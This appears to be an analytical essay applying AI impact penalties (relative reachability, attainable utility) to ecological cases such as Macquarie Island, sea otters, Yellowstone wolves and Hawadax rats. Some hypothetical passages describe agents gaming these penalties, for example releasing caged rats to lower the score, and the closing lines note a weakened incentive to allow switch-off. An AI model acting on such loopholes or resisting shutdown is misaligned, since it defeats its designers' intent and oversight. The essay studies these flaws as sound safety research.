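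In their future-task experiments, Krakovna and colleagues tuned a different penalty. They tried weights of 0.3, 1, 3, 10 and upwards, with a task reward of 1, and kept the highest one that still let the agent complete its task. On this island, none of those weights is in the useful range for RR, though 3 is in the range for AUP.

A finer list of weights wouldn't help a designer who tuned the weight in the cascade world. The highest weight that lets the agent finish its task there is just under 1.38, and finishing the task destroys the vegetation. To prevent that, the designer would have to tune in the benign world, get a weight just under 2, and use it in the cascade world. That requires knowing in advance that the world used for tuning is harmless.

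The range also moves with the reward. If removing the cats is worth 2 instead of 1, the useful weights for RR run from 2.76 to 4, and none of the old ones work. Any increase of 45% or more has this effect. *Low impact agency* (2023) notes more generally that the safe and effective range may be unstable. It adds that the agent may know of long-term effects its designers don't, so the designers may be wrong about whether their chosen weight is still inside the range.

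So far the agent has been certain that the collapse will happen. If it expects the collapse with probability $p$, RR with rollouts becomes $0.5 + 0.225p$. With $\beta$ at 1.5, the agent leaves the cats in place only if it thinks the collapse is at least 74% likely. With $\beta$ at 1.9, the threshold falls to 12%. Both weights are inside the useful range, but they produce very different levels of caution, and a designer couldn't tell from the weight alone which level they had chosen.

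The range widens if the penalty exempts the effect the designer wants. Armstrong and Levinstein propose such an exemption because people usually know what they want an AI to achieve much better than they know everything it might damage. Their version exempts the content of a message that the AI sends, and they warn that the message itself may still be dangerous. The equivalent here is to count only the two states without cats, or only the two vegetation rewards. RR with rollouts and AUP then both give 0 in the benign world and 0.45 in the cascade world, and any weight above 2.22 separates the two worlds. But this works only if the designer is sure that the absence of cats is acceptable in itself and has remembered to include the vegetation.

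### If the agent could restore the vegetation

The cascade world is harsher than Macquarie Island was, because the island's plants grew back after managers removed the rabbits. *Vegetation recovery, 10 years on* (Harris, 2020) shows this regrowth in photographs.

Suppose the vegetation still turns bare one step after the cats go, but the agent can remove the rabbits and restore it. In the rollout the island is bare from the second step onwards, as before, but the agent could now get back to intact vegetation from the bare state. Only the two states with cats become unreachable, so RR falls back to 0.5. The penalty is then the same as in the benign world, so the useful range of weights disappears.

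If the agent could have restored the vegetation, undiscounted RR would therefore have penalized the real cascade no more than a removal with no consequences. A weight above 2 would have stopped the removal and a weight below 2 would have allowed it, but the rabbits would not have affected the decision in either case.

This version of RR is also unaffected by how long the repair takes, unlike a version with discounted reachability. If each step multiplies reachability by 0.9, RR with rollouts is 0.475 both in the benign world and when the repair takes one step. It rises to about 0.60 when the repair takes ten steps and to 0.675 when the collapse is permanent.

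The agent can restore the vegetation but has no reason to. By the time it could act, the stepwise baseline is itself a bare island, so RR gives no penalty for leaving it bare, and the agent has already received the task reward. AUP makes matters slightly worse by giving a penalty of 0.05 for restoring the vegetation, because doing so changes the agent's prospects on two of the four rewards. Krakovna and colleagues' example of the open door has the same structure. Unlike this agent, the managers on Macquarie Island cared about the vegetation, which is why they repaired the damage.

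While the cats are still there, the same feature of RR lets the agent strip the whole island bare and leave it that way without penalty, because the agent could restore the vegetation. AUP gives a penalty of 0.05 for this.

Some damage also persists after the vegetation regrows. *Slow recovery of stream invertebrates on subantarctic Macquarie Island* (2023) reports an average of 11.6 kinds of invertebrates per stream site in 1992, when rabbits were scarce, and between 7.4 and 8.4 in 2008 and 2010, when they had overgrazed the island. By 2016 the vegetation had regrown substantially, but the average was still 8.2. Recovery could take a decade or more, according to the study.

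A model with only two vegetation states leaves this out. Suppose the model also records whether stream life is rich or poor, and that stream life becomes permanently poor whenever the vegetation turns bare. Six combinations are then possible. The benign figure stays at 0.5, but the figure for the cascade with restorable vegetation rises from 0.5 to 0.65, so the two worlds have different figures again. RR detects the harm only if someone has included the streams in the model.

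### A safeguard that has to continue

On Macquarie Island, the safeguard was the myxoma virus, which managers had to keep releasing to control the rabbits. In the equivalent version of the toy model, the agent can keep the vegetation intact after the cats are gone only by controlling the rabbits at every step. If it misses a step, the vegetation collapses permanently.

RR with rollouts gives 0.725 for removing the cats in this world, the same as if control were impossible, because an inaction rollout assumes that the agent does nothing after its latest action. Lindner and colleagues object to this assumption in general. They point out that an agent that jumps can't plan its landing if the rollout lets it take no further action, and they suggest rollouts that follow the agent's own policy.

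AUP without rollouts makes the opposite assumption. The value of the "vegetation intact" reward is what the agent could collect by doing everything possible for that goal, including controlling the rabbits forever. That value is still 1 after the cats are gone, so the AUP penalty is 0.275, as in the benign world. With a penalty weight of 3, the agent removes the cats.

The agent then has no reason to control the rabbits. If it does nothing for a step, its action matches the no-op and the penalty is zero. If it controls them, the vegetation survives when it would otherwise have collapsed, which changes the "vegetation intact" value from 0 to 1 and the "vegetation bare" value from 1 to 0.9. The average change is 0.275. AUP allowed the removal of the cats because the agent could protect the vegetation, but the agent would incur the same penalty at every step for protecting it as it did for removing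 the cats.

Rollouts that follow the agent's own policy would correctly predict that it stops controlling the rabbits, so they would give a high penalty for removing the cats, as the inaction rollout does. If the agent's policy were to keep controlling the rabbits, they would give a low penalty.

### How much depends on the way the states are drawn

The figure of 0.5 for the intended removal comes from the choice of states, half of which have cats in them, not from anything about cats or islands. Armstrong and Levinstein describe the same choice for their own penalties, which sort possible worlds into cells and treat all the worlds in a cell as equivalent. They hope to limit a powerful AI with millions or even billions of varied measurements, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Lindner and colleagues, drawing on the same paper, warn that too much detail can lead an agent to base decisions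 on things that don't matter.

One of the main results, that RR needs rollouts to separate the cascade world from the benign one, can change when a third level of vegetation, "patchy", is added. Suppose the collapse goes straight from intact to bare. Just after the cats are removed, the vegetation is still intact, but the agent can no longer reach a patchy island without cats. It could have done so from the baseline by thinning the vegetation before removing the cats. RR without rollouts is therefore 4/6, or 0.67, in the cascade world, compared with 0.5 in the benign world. Rollouts raise the cascade figure to 0.82.

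Extra goals affect AUP differently. If the designer adds 16 auxiliary rewards unrelated to cats or vegetation, the averages fall from 0.275 and 0.5 to 0.055 and 0.1. The ratio between the two worlds' averages is unchanged, but the useful weights are now between 10 and 18.2, so the designer has to tune the weight again.

The penalty also depends on the length of a step. The model puts the collapse one step after the removal. On Macquarie Island, the last cat was removed in 2000 and the damage was widespread by 2007. If a step is a year and the collapse comes seven steps later, RR with rollouts is 0.62 instead of 0.725. If a step is a month and the discount is still 0.9, the collapse comes 84 steps later and adds almost nothing to 0.5, so the agent would incur almost no penalty for the loss of the vegetation even though it foresaw it.

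The last change adds the presence or absence of rabbits to each state, which makes eight states. The agent can remove the rabbits at any time but can't bring them back. If there are rabbits but no cats, the vegetation turns bare, and the agent can restore it only after removing the rabbits. RR with rollouts for removing the cats is now 0.61, up from 0.5 in the four-state version with restorable vegetation. The difference comes from a single lost state, an island with rabbits, no cats and intact vegetation, which would have lasted only one step anyway.

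This version also lets the agent choose the order, and removing the rabbits before the cats would avoid the collapse. But removing the rabbits is irreversible and rules out half of the eight states, for a penalty of 0.5. Removing the cats afterwards adds 0.25, for a total of 0.75. Removing only the cats and letting the vegetation collapse has a total penalty of 0.61, and the agent gets its reward a step sooner. Whatever the penalty's weight, an agent that acts at all will remove the cats and leave the rabbits.

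## What counts as a neutral baseline for an ecosystem?

The toy model of Macquarie Island had an obvious baseline, because nothing on the island changed until the agent acted. Real islands change every year, and people are usually managing them already. On a real island, each of the three baselines would lead an agent to preserve a different state of the ecosystem, and an ecologist might prefer a state that none of them would preserve.

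### The starting state

An agent with the starting-state baseline protects whatever it finds on its first day, including introduced species. On Macquarie Island, rabbits were abundant in the late 1970s, scarce for much of the 1980s and abundant again in 2005. An agent that started in 2005 and counted every change would have treated the regrowth of the vegetation as damage, while one that started in 1985 would have treated the same plants as something to preserve.

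The agent would also resist changes that nobody caused. Turner and colleagues point out that this baseline can penalize an agent for the movement of a clock's hands. The equivalent in an ecosystem is the change of seasons, or succession, in which shrubs and then trees replace the grass on open ground. Suppose an agent has to mend the fence around an abandoned pasture while saplings are coming up. Each sapling takes the pasture further from its starting state, so the agent has a reason to pull it up, although mending the fence doesn't require it.

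People sometimes use something like a starting-state baseline too. In Oceana's *Daniel Pauly and George Monbiot in conversation about "shifting baselines syndrome"*, the writer George Monbiot complains that British conservation protects land that sheep have stripped of most of its wildlife, because people have come to see it as natural. This is a campaigner's view, and some people value grazed hills for their own sake.

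This baseline still has some merit. In the Sushi gridworld, interference was wrong because a person wanted to eat the sushi. But on an island where a seabird is dying out, conservationists may want the agent to stop a change it didn't cause. An agent that arrived on Little Barrier Island in the 1970s would have had a reason to save the few remaining black petrels, but also a reason to keep the cats that were eating them.

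### The world without the agent's actions

With the inaction baseline, the agent has no reason to pull up the saplings, which would have grown anyway. It also has no reason to save the petrels if they would have died out without its help, because an island with no petrels then matches the baseline. If the measure counts gains as well as losses, the agent incurs a penalty for as long as it keeps them alive.

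The same baseline can reward an agent for bringing back a pest. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent earns 10 points on the day it clears an island of rats, then loses 0.2 points for every month the island differs from the baseline, which still has rats. If the rats stay gone for ten years, the penalties total 24 points and the agent's net score is -14. If the agent keeps a few rats in a cage and releases them after a month, its net score is 9.8.

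Undiscounted RR that counts only losses doesn't create this incentive if the agent could put the rats back, but AUP and discounted RR can. With either of those, the designer could reward the agent for every month without rats, which is the remedy Krakovna and colleagues proposed for the vase on the belt. This remedy suits eradication better than many other tasks because managers can keep checking whether the rats are gone.

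The inaction baseline also gives the agent a reason to repair its own damage. In the toy model where the agent can restore the vegetation, AUP with the stepwise baseline penalized the repair by 0.05. With the inaction baseline, a hand calculation for the same case gives a penalty of 0.325 at each step while the slopes are bare and 0.275 once the plants are back, so the agent gains by restoring them. But the absence of the cats now adds 0.275 at every step, not just once. Discounted at 0.9 per step, this comes to 2.75, so even in the benign world the agent removes the cats only if $\beta$ is below about 0.36, a tenth of the limit with the stepwise baseline.

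The longer the agent runs, the harder it is to say what would have happened without it. Suppose a seabird colony would vary between 400 and 900 pairs with the weather, and the forecast for a world without the agent is 700. A count of 500 then looks like a large impact, although it is an ordinary bad year. Lindner and colleagues suggest comparing the probability distribution of outcomes given the agent's actions with the distribution given inaction. They knew of no method that did this. It would avoid penalizing the agent for the weather, but a real loss of 50 pairs would barely show against so much natural variation.

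### The stepwise baseline and shifting baselines

With the stepwise baseline, any loss the agent has already caused is present in both of the worlds being compared. Anything people destroyed before the agent arrived never counts.

In 1995 the fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly described a human version of this problem called *shifting baselines*. Each generation of fisheries scientists took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal and measured later losses from there. If a stock falls by 20% in each of ten generations, only 11% of it is left at the end, but no generation has seen a decline of more than 20%. Older records could correct this, but Pauly says in the Oceana conversation that many fisheries scientists regard information about the past as merely anecdotal.

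The stepwise baseline shifts faster than the scientists' baseline did, because it resets at every step. The agent still incurs a penalty for each new loss it causes, so it can't avoid the penalty by depleting a fish stock slowly, but it has no reason to restore the stock afterward.

### When doing nothing is an intervention

In 1999, staff on Macquarie Island were still releasing myxoma virus to control the rabbits. If an agent had taken over that job, its no-op would presumably have meant releasing no virus. This would have resembled Krakovna and colleagues' example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing leads to a crash.

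On the island, doing nothing leads to a surge in rabbits. With rollouts, the stepwise baseline therefore includes slopes that the rabbits will soon strip. The agent could drive vehicles over the tussock grass with little penalty, because the rabbits are forecast to eat it anyway. Meanwhile, each release of the virus would count as a change to the island. The managers, by contrast, would have seen the releases as routine and stopping them as the drastic step.

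Many kinds of management have this structure, including culls, trap lines, fences and controlled fires. Some are very old. *Disrupting and diversifying the values, voices and governance principles* (Salomon, Okamoto and colleagues, 2023) describes the clam gardens of North America's northwest coast, which are rock-walled terraces that can double clam production. People had to rebuild them as the sea level changed. An agent that took over a clam garden and did nothing would let it decay.

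A neutral baseline is hard to define partly because "doing nothing" has two meanings in this literature. Krakovna and colleagues use an agent that is present and takes the no-op at every step. Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which nobody ever switched the agent on. Lindner and colleagues mention only in a footnote that the two differ, because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. The difference is large on a managed island. If the agent replaced the staff who released the virus, nobody releases it while the agent is idle, but a world without the agent still has staff to release it.

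The second meaning seems better, but it makes the baseline depend on facts unrelated to rabbits. If the agency would have cut the programme for lack of money, a world without the agent has no releases either. The designer would have to know what the agency's budget would have been.

### Would continuing present management be safer?

For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest a baseline of following the road, but warn that such a policy is hard to define without reference to the task. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could design a default policy they know to be safe, but say this takes time and isn't always feasible. For an ecosystem, the obvious candidate is continuing present management.

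Using the default policy as the baseline works well for Macquarie Island in 1999. Stopping the virus would count as an impact, and the agent could no longer justify damaging the vegetation on the grounds that rabbits were about to eat it. But once the virus ran out, nobody could have followed that policy. The baseline would still have included a working virus programme, so the agent would have been penalised for rabbits it could not control.

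The policy does much worse in China in 1959, when present management meant killing sparrows. An agent that kept killing them would have matched the baseline, while one that called off the campaign would have been penalized for every change that followed, including the return of the sparrows.

"Continuing" a policy can also mean different things. Suppose hunters take 100 birds a year from a population of 1,000, and the population then falls to 500. Under a fixed quota, they still take 100, which is now a fifth of the birds. Under a 10% quota, they take 50. If the policy is to keep the population at 1,000, they stop hunting. All three policies fit what the managers were doing before the decline. Where an agency has written down how its quota depends on abundance, a designer can copy the rule. Otherwise, someone has to guess what the managers would have done in conditions they never faced.

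Continuing present management is still a better default than abandoning it, at least where a sudden stop would do harm. But the agent then treats whatever the managers had decided as neutral, even if they had bad reasons for it.

### Reference conditions and novel ecosystems

Ecologists who restore damaged places often use a *historical reference condition*, the state of the ecosystem at some earlier time, usually before a particular kind of disturbance. The Society for Ecological Restoration's international standards describe a more careful version, a reference model that estimates what the site would be like now if nobody had degraded it, adjusted for changes such as a warming climate. This resembles the inaction baseline, except that it leaves out the actions of the people who damaged the site rather than those of the AI agent.

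If a side-effect penalty used a reference condition as its baseline, an agent on a degraded island would incur a penalty from the first step, because the island is already far from its reference. The agent could reduce the penalty by restoring the island, whatever its task was. For example, an agent sent to mend a fence might remove the island's cats. By Krakovna and colleagues' definition, this restoration is interference because the task didn't require it, even if everyone is pleased with it.

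Restoring an ecosystem to its historical reference may also be impossible. Ecologists use the term *novel ecosystem* for a combination of species that people brought about, that has no historical counterpart, and that nobody can practically reverse. Managers of such a place may give up on the historical reference and ask what they want from the species that live there now. Critics worry that managers will apply the label to places they could still restore. Using a novel ecosystem as a baseline therefore involves both choosing a starting state and judging which changes can't be reversed.

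### Which past should sea otters return to?

Choosing a historical baseline can be difficult even when the evidence is unusually good, as it is for sea otters. Otters eat the urchins that graze on kelp, but they also eat the clams, crabs and abalone that people harvest. *Species recovery and recolonization of past habitats* (Hughes, Wasson and colleagues, 2019) reports that the fur trade cut the world's otter population from an estimated 150,000–300,000 to about 2,000. Shellfish fisheries then developed on coasts without otters. In British Columbia, commercial fishing depleted the northern abalone so badly that Canada still lists it as endangered.

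The otters have since returned to parts of the coast, thanks to legal protection and reintroductions. Salomon and colleagues report that certain shellfish are now so scarce along some long stretches of coast that Indigenous communities can no longer harvest them locally. These communities have a constitutional right to gather shellfish for food, but Canadian law doesn't allow them to hunt otters, or even scare them away, to protect the harvest.

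A baseline set just before the fur trade would still include human influence, because people had hunted and controlled otters on the coast for at least 12,000 years. Archaeological sites suggest that otters were rare or absent where people gathered shellfish. Part of the evidence is the size of mussels. *Archaeological and Contemporary Evidence Indicates Low Sea Otter Prevalence* finds that mussel shells from old settlements were significantly larger than living mussels at modern sites with otters. The paper concludes that people kept otters below the number the coast could support, at least near settlements.

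Mussel size is indirect evidence. People may have carried home the largest mussels. On one part of the coast, modern sites that otters had occupied longer had fewer large mussels, but this pattern did not hold on another part. Present-day observations still support the conclusion, because shellfish can recover where hunting, or the risk of it, keeps otters away.

California had a different history. Otter remains outnumber those of any other wild mammal in the Emeryville Shellmound, a huge refuse heap on San Francisco Bay, and early Spanish visitors found the bay full of otters. People there hunted them for thousands of years without making them scarce. A single historical reference for the whole Pacific coast would therefore be wrong for at least part of it.

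For a stretch of coast in British Columbia, the choice of reference would affect an agent roughly as follows:

| Coast used as the baseline | Sea otters | What would count as a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| A coast with no people | As many as the food supports | Any hunting |
| Before the fur trade | Present, but scarce near shellfish grounds | Otters spreading onto those grounds |
| The early twentieth century | Absent | Any return of otters, and of the kelp that follows |
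| Today, with the law unchanged | Spreading under legal protection | A return to hunting |

How large California's otter population seems depends just as much on the reference point. Fewer than 50 otters were known there in 1914, all on one remote stretch of coast. By 2018 there were more than 3,000, over 60 times as many and enough to meet the official threshold for considering whether to take them off the endangered list. But that was still about four-fifths below the estimated 16,000 the state could support.

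Even views of where otters belong have changed. Hughes and colleagues point out that the otters still alive in 1914 happened to live beside kelp forests, so scientists and the public came to think of otters as kelp forest animals, and the recovery plan did not include estuaries as target habitats. Yet by a deliberately conservative estimate, San Francisco Bay alone could support about 6,600 otters, more than twice the number in all of California in 2018.

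Salomon and colleagues argue that a baseline without hunters contains a value judgement, because it treats people as outsiders who disturb nature. They propose letting otters feed freely in some areas and allowing Indigenous hunters to keep them out of others. Several of the authors are hereditary leaders in the Nations that would regain this authority, so they have a stake in the outcome, as does everyone else who uses the coast. Better archaeology wouldn't settle the disagreement, because it is mostly about who should eat the shellfish.

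### Can a baseline be free of value judgements?

The best argument that a baseline can be neutral comes from Krakovna and colleagues. In their account, a baseline is a purely causal claim about what would have happened by default, however bad that may be. People who disagree about whether otters should return can still agree about whether a particular machine brought them back. The designer's values can still enter through the task reward and the choice of deviation measure.

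Using the world without the agent as the baseline works for an agent that comes from outside to do a limited job. If a robot lands on Macquarie Island to repair a weather station, we know roughly what the island would have been like without the robot. Forecasting that world may be difficult, but it is a factual problem that the designer can solve without deciding whether the island should have rabbits.

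Penalizing departures from a baseline makes sense only if those departures tend to be bad. Lindner and colleagues trace this idea to an assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* shows how much a baseline's value can depend on that assumption. It treats the value of a world without the agent as the line between beneficial and harmful performance. In its gridworld example, that value is about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the good state people had already created and 3.7 from improvements they would go on making. A course of events unrelated to what people want is worth 0.

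For someone who cares about petrels, an island where introduced cats are wiping them out is a realistic case of people starting from a bad state and making it worse, although the paper describes such cases as contrived. The line between benefit and harm is then very low. If every petrel would otherwise die, an agent that saves one pair counts as beneficial, even if it could easily have saved them all.

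The same paper notes that people's preferences may suit their environment because people evolved in it, as with the need for oxygen. This is only a weak reason to trust the status quo for ecosystems, because people can also come to depend on a damaged ecosystem. Shellfish fisheries, for example, adapted to a coast without otters in less than two centuries.

The causal argument also gets weaker when the agent takes over a job that people were already doing, because there is then no single world without the agent. The designer has to decide whether the old staff would have stayed, whether they would have kept the same quota or rule, and whether the agent is responsible for harm that follows when it stops. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the right default is often unclear and leave the choice outside the scope of their paper. Some of these questions have factual answers, but people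 who agree on every fact could still disagree about whether the agent is responsible.

A designer can therefore avoid most value judgements about the baseline only when the agent is a visitor, not the manager. When the agent is the manager, the designer still doesn't have to settle what the ideal island would look like. It may be enough for the people with authority over the island to say which programmes must continue, by what rule, and what should happen if one becomes impossible. On Macquarie Island, that would have meant deciding, before the cats were gone, what to do if the virus ran out.

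## Which ecological changes would the penalties flag, rightly or wrongly?

If the agent's model of an ecosystem is correct and includes every species that matters, RR and AUP should work best against extinctions and regime shifts, which are hard or impossible to undo. But the penalties also apply when managers want a change to be permanent. The penalties calculated below are hand-worked examples that use the stepwise inaction baseline, not experimental results.

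### Extinction

Suppose an island has ten native species, and the agent can wipe out any of them but can't bring any back. If the state records only which species are present, there are 1,024 possible states. The agent can reach all of them from the intact island, but after one extinction it can reach only the 512 that lack the lost species, so the undiscounted RR penalty is 0.5. This large penalty is the same whether the lost species is an obscure beetle or the island's only parrot.

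Later extinctions add less to the penalty. The second cuts the reachable states from 512 to 256 and adds 0.25, while the tenth adds only 0.001. The penalty would therefore give an agent that had already destroyed nine species almost no reason to spare the last.

AUP behaves differently if it has one auxiliary reward for the presence of each of the ten species. If the designer averages the changes over all the rewards, each extinction adds 0.1 to the penalty, whatever the order. The original formula from Turner and colleagues divides by what the agent could still attain, so the penalty rises from about 0.1 for the first extinction to about 1 for the last. Someone who thinks the last few species matter most would prefer the original formula.

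Many extinctions that managers deal with are local, meaning the species survives elsewhere. If the agent could bring in new animals from there, undiscounted RR gives no penalty for the loss. Whether a local extinction counts as permanent therefore depends on whether the designer includes reintroduction among the actions in the model.

### Kelp forests and urchin barrens

A regime shift can remove options even if every species survives. Sea otters eat urchins, and where otters are scarce, urchins can graze a kelp forest down to bare rock, known as an urchin barren. *Complex trophic interactions in kelp forest ecosystems* (Estes, Danner and colleagues) describes several shifts between the two states in southwest Alaska in recent decades. Overhunting of otters and their later recovery caused the earlier shifts. Estes, Tinker and Bodkin (2010) surveyed 34 combinations of island and time in the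 Aleutian Islands and found two distinct states, which they could predict from the density of otters.

If kelp collapses when otters fall to one density but returns only when they reach a higher one, the ecosystem shows *hysteresis*. Hysteresis raises an RR penalty because the old states take more steps to reach.

Suppose otter numbers have four levels, from 3 down to 0, and the agent can raise or lower them by one level per step. On a coast without hysteresis, kelp grows at every level except 0. On a coast with hysteresis, kelp also disappears at level 0, but it returns only when otters are back at level 3. That coast has six states instead of four, because levels 1 and 2 can occur with either kelp or urchins. With reachability discounted at 0.9 per step, RR gives these penalties:

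| Change in otter level | Without hysteresis | With hysteresis |
|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 0.025 | 0.017 |
| 2 to 1 | 0.048 | 0.032 |
| 1 to 0 | 0.068 | 0.122 |

With hysteresis, the agent needs three steps after the last change to get any kelp back and five to return to kelp with otters at level 1, whereas without it the agent could undo the change in one step. The penalty for the last change is therefore almost four times the penalty for the change before it. If the agent earns 1 point the first time it reaches each lower level, any $\beta$ between about 8.2 and 31.5 makes it stop at level 1, just before the collapse. Stopping there is close to what a cautious manager would want.

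Undiscounted RR gives no penalty for any of these changes, because the agent can always return eventually. It would give one only if the loss of kelp were permanent. If urchins persisted even with otters at level 3, there would be a seventh state. The agent could then no longer reach any of the three states with kelp, and undiscounted RR would be 3/7, or 0.43.

The Aleutian survey is better evidence for a threshold than for hysteresis. If the gap between the two densities were wide, islands with moderate numbers of otters could be in either state, and density alone would predict the state poorly. The Alaskan shifts show that kelp can return when otters do, so the version of the model that treats the change as permanent probably overstates the loss there.

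As in the toy model, a welcome change can receive the same penalty as a harmful one. If an agent starts in an urchin barren with otters at level 2 and raises them by one level, the kelp grows back. The agent's penalty is 0.122, the same as for destroying the kelp, because returning to the urchin barren would now take five steps.

### How reversible was the loss of Yellowstone's wolves?

In these models the number of steps back is given. In Yellowstone National Park, ecologists still disagree about it three decades after wolves returned.

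The US government adopted a policy of targeting wolves in 1907, as Spalding (2025) recounts in *Yellowstone's Wolves And The Controversy Racking Ecologists Right Now*, and none were left in Yellowstone by the late 1920s. Cougars had also become scarce. Elk then browsed streamside willows heavily in the northern part of the park. Beavers need willows for food and dams, and The Wildlife Society reports that they had disappeared from this area by the 1940s. Without beaver dams, streams cut deeper into their beds and the water table fell.

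Managers reintroduced wolves from Canada in 1995 and 1996. Cougars and grizzly bears recovered naturally at about the same time, according to EcoPress (2024), a Colorado State University publication. The question was whether restoring the predators would also restore the willows.

Hobbs, Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Does restoring apex predators to food webs restore ecosystems?*, report a 20-year experiment on this. They gave willows simulated beaver dams, protection from browsing, both or neither. Only willows with both grew to the height expected of a restored community. Those with neither stayed well below it and were no taller than willows at 21 randomly chosen sites, so the experimental plots seem to represent the wider area.

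Bilyeu, Cooper and Hobbs (2008), in *Water tables constrain height recovery of willow on Yellowstone's northern range*, found that fenced willows averaged 106 cm after four years, compared with 147 cm where the water table was also higher. Hobbs and colleagues conclude that the predators' return did not restore the streamside plants.

Ripple, Beschta and colleagues (2025), in *The strength of the Yellowstone trophic cascade after wolf reintroduction*, used height data from the same project and reported a strong recovery. At the unfenced sites, average height rose from 92 cm in 2001 to 192 cm in 2020. They converted each plant's height $h$, in metres, into a crown volume $V$, in cubic metres, with an equation from other researchers:

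$$\ln V = 3.2511\,\ln h - 1.1763$$

Average crown volume rose from 0.3 to 4.8 cubic metres, or about 1,500%. In the original paper, this increase was larger than 82% of the effects in a worldwide analysis of trophic cascades, and a later correction raised that figure to about 98%. Doubling $h$ in the equation multiplies $V$ by about 9.5, which accounts for most of the difference between a doubling of height and a 16-fold rise in volume.

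A published reply, *Flawed analysis invalidates claim of a strong Yellowstone trophic cascade* (MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues, 2025), calls the equation circular because it uses height to predict a volume that was itself calculated from height and two widths. This objection is only partly right. If width were unrelated to height, volume would be proportional to height and the exponent would be about 1. The exponent of 3.25 shows that the taller willows in that sample were also wider. But the equation adds no new evidence about the willows in the long experiment, whose crowns nobody had measured. The researchers who developed the equation also warned against using it on moderately or heavily browsed plants.

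The more serious problem is that the researchers measured different plots in different years. Of the 22 plots with data for 2020, only three also had data for 2001. If the other 19 already had taller willows in 2001, the reported growth is too large, in height as well as volume. MacNulty, Cooper and colleagues add that the worldwide analysis assumed plant communities had stabilized, which Yellowstone's have not, and that hunters outside the park also helped reduce elk numbers. Cooper was also an author of the willow experiment, so the critics have a stake in this dispute.

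Ripple told Spalding that field measurements support the assumed crown shape and that the objection about data collection would apply to every other analysis of Yellowstone's cascades. Ripple still considers the cascade strong in many places, though weaker where there are many bison.

A similar dispute over aspen was also partly about arithmetic. MacNulty, Brice and colleagues (2025) recalculated a reported 152-fold increase in saplings as 17.5-fold in *Overstating trophic cascade strength following large carnivore restoration in Yellowstone*. That is still a large increase, but according to ScienceAlert's *Yellowstone Wolves' Forest Revival Was Overstated, Scientists Say*, the critics also say that a small minority of plots had too much influence on the results.

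The two sides disagree less about reversibility than the titles of their papers suggest. Ripple and colleagues accept that deeper streams and lower water tables have held back willows away from the water, which they call hysteresis. The willows have probably recovered in some places and not in others. The experiment is the better evidence on whether predators alone can complete the recovery.

For an agent about to exterminate the wolves in 1914, the two readings can lead to different penalties. One state that contributes to the penalty is the park with wolves, beavers and tall willows. Suppose, using invented durations, that once the willows have declined, getting back to that state takes 25 years if the strong-recovery reading is right, and 100 years if the agent also has to rebuild dams and wait for the water table to rise. With reachability discounted at 0.99 per year, the loss for this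 state is 0.22 on the first reading and 0.63 on the second. At 0.9 per year, it is 0.93 and almost exactly 1, so the designer would have little reason to care which reading is right.

Undiscounted RR might not produce a penalty under either reading, because the agent could bring wolves from Canada, build dams and put up fences. Hobbs and colleagues grew willows to the expected height using dams and fences. Their experiment shows that recovery is possible, at least on small plots, and that predators alone were not enough. Undiscounted RR would count the old state as lost only if no amount of work could restore it across the whole area.

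### Hawadax and the penalty on success

Later managers wanted to reverse the consequences of killing Yellowstone's wolves, but managers who eradicate an invasive species want the change to last. If the agent can't bring the species back, it incurs a penalty for achieving its goal, as it did for removing the cats in the toy model. In a rat eradication, for example, the designer could remove most of that penalty by giving the agent the ability to fetch more rats by boat, which no manager would want it to do.

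An action's benefits can add to its penalty. Rats probably reached Hawadax (formerly Rat Island), in Alaska's Aleutian chain, when a Japanese ship ran aground there in the 1780s. They ate shorebirds, which would otherwise have eaten the snails, limpets and other animals that graze on seaweed. Managers eradicated the rats in 2008. Kurle, Zilliacus and colleagues surveyed the shore that year and again in 2013 and 2019 for *Indirect effects of invasive rat removal* (2021).

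Five years after the eradication, most of the expected changes had not appeared. After 11 years, the shore resembled those of islands without rats. Black oystercatchers were nine times as common on the survey routes as before, though they had started from a very low number, and active nests had risen from one to five. Fleshy algae, the soft seaweeds, covered 38% of the survey plots, up from 25.5%.

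Most of the animals on the rocks became much scarcer. Snails fell from about 360 per square metre to 31, isopods (small crustaceans) from 86 to 2, and mussels from 55 to fewer than one. Limpets and sea stars declined too. Kurle and colleagues count this as a recovery because of an earlier survey of 23 Aleutian islands, where shores with and without rats differed so consistently that researchers could usually tell from the species present whether an island had rats. They had no island with rats for comparison over the same years, so other causes could have contributed. A marine heatwave is an unlikely cause because it reduced fleshy algae elsewhere in Alaska.

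The AUP penalty for this eradication can be worked out with four auxiliary rewards. Each pays 1 for every year in which its condition holds, with a discount of 0.99 per year and totals scaled from 0 to 1. To keep the sums simple, suppose that the shore stays in its grazed condition for 11 years after the eradication and then recovers all at once, and that the agent can't bring the rats back. With inaction rollouts, the values are:

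| Auxiliary reward | If the rats stay | After the eradication | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rats present | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rats absent | 0.99 | 1 | +0.01 |
| Shore grazed | 1 | 0.01 | −0.99 |
| Shore recovered | 0.89 | 0.99 | +0.11 |

If the rats stay, the value of a recovered shore is already 0.89, because the agent could still eradicate them a year later and wait for the shore to recover. The absolute changes average 0.53, compared with 0.25 if the eradication had made no difference to the shore. The welcome recovery therefore roughly doubles the penalty, and a manager using AUP to choose between two islands would have a reason to pick the one where removing rats would do less good.

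### What would it cost to allow the good changes?

The simplest remedy is a lower $\beta$. If the eradication earns a task reward of 1, the agent carries it out when $\beta$ is below about 1.9. But the same weight applies to all the agent's other actions. Suppose a fuel spill would permanently ruin the shore, so that it could be neither grazed nor recovered, but would not affect the rats. The AUP penalty for the spill is 0.47, less than for the eradication. If causing the spill also earned a reward of 1, any $\beta$ low enough to allow the eradication would also allow the spill.

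This comparison is harsh, because a careless act usually saves the agent only a little time or money. If the act earns a reward of 0.1 instead of 1, any $\beta$ above about 0.21 prevents the spill. As with the omelette, a low weight prevents damage only if the damaging shortcut earns little reward.

Another remedy is to count only decreases, as the standard version of RR does. On Hawadax, this lowers the penalty only from 0.53 to 0.50, because the recovered shore replaces a grazed one and the measure still counts that loss. Separate auxiliary rewards for each kind of animal might not help either. Snails, mussels and most of the others declined, and an agent that couldn't restore their numbers while the birds were there would incur a penalty for each kind.

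The off-switch experiments of Krakovna and colleagues showed that counting only decreases also weakens the agent's reason to let people switch it off. In the Hawadax case, the designer would accept that risk to remove a small part of the penalty for the recovery.

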